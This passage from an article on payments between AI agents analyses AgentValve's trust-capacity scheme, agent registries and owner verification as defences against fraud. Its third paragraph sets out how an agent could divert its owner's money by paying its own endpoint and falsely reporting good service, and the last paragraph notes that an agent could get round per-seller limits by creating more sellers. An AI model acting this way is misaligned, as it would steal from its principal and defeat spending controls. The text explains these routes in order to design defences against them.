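Zhang and colleagues accept that anyone can create fake identities, so they try to limit what those identities can take. In their system, AgentValve, each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the buyer to the seller.

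Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest agent for up to $10. The dishonest agent can create 10,000 identities that trust each other for $1,000 each, but all payments from honest agents must cross those two links, so the honest agents can lose at most $20. A payment ties up capacity along its route. A report of good service from the buyer frees that capacity, and a report of bad service removes it permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit.

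This protects honest buyers, but an agent that diverts its owner's money is a dishonest buyer. It could pay its own endpoint $10, report good service and use the same capacity again, moving the $50 in five rounds. The company could prevent this by reserving the right to give feedback, but a person would then have to judge what the agent bought.

The endpoint would first need to gain someone's trust, which it can do by paying a fee to one of the agents that start the network. The system also costs 4 to 21 cents per payment at recent Ethereum prices, so it is currently too expensive for one-cent purchases.

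### What a verified owner would add

Registries can already record claims about ownership. Hodge notes that these claims are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make them. An owner can also choose to prove control of a web domain, which links an endpoint to a site but not to a person. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* reproduces a list of suggested review labels that includes "ownerVerified", which means that the endpoint belongs to the agent's owner. The label doesn't identify the owner.

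Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a proposal for verifying registered agents, has a verification provider fetch an agent's registration file and examine details such as its wallet address, endpoints and contract code. The proposal doesn't list a legal owner among these details.

To test for self-payment, someone would have to do more than collect a name. They would need to:

- verify the person or company that owns the seller
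- confirm that the payout address belongs to that owner
- compare the owner with whoever runs the paying agent

Card onboarding leaves out the last step. The company would have to make that comparison itself, which it could do because it knows its own staff and suppliers.

When an AP2 mandate restricts which companies may start a bank payment, it must include each company's legal name and a domain secured by a European website certificate. AP2 doesn't require the same of merchants. If it did, an agent acting alone would have trouble becoming a payee, because it has no legal name to certify. A dishonest employee could still register a company and have the owner's agent pay it, but the owner would then know whom to sue.

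There are good privacy reasons not to make every seller do this. Payments on a public blockchain are permanent, and so are the links in ERC-8004 entries. Once a legal name is attached to an address, anyone can see what that person earned and which addresses paid them. The format AP2 uses for its mandates can solve part of this problem. It lets the holder reveal some fields and hide others, so a seller could prove that a trusted company had verified its owner without publishing the name. The company would keep the name and release it if a court asked.

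The loss of open access is harder to fix. ERC-8004 exists so that strangers can trade without anyone's permission, but a verification company would make them ask for it. The company might not serve every country, just as Stripe's stablecoin payments don't. It would also charge for its work, and most sellers in Coinbase's Bazaar earn very little, so a programmer selling a weather feed would probably give up.

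It makes more sense for buyers to set the requirement than for the protocols to impose it. A company could let its agent buy from anyone for the first few dollars and insist on a verified owner after that. The limit would have to apply to all unverified sellers combined, because an agent could get around a per-seller limit by creating more sellers.
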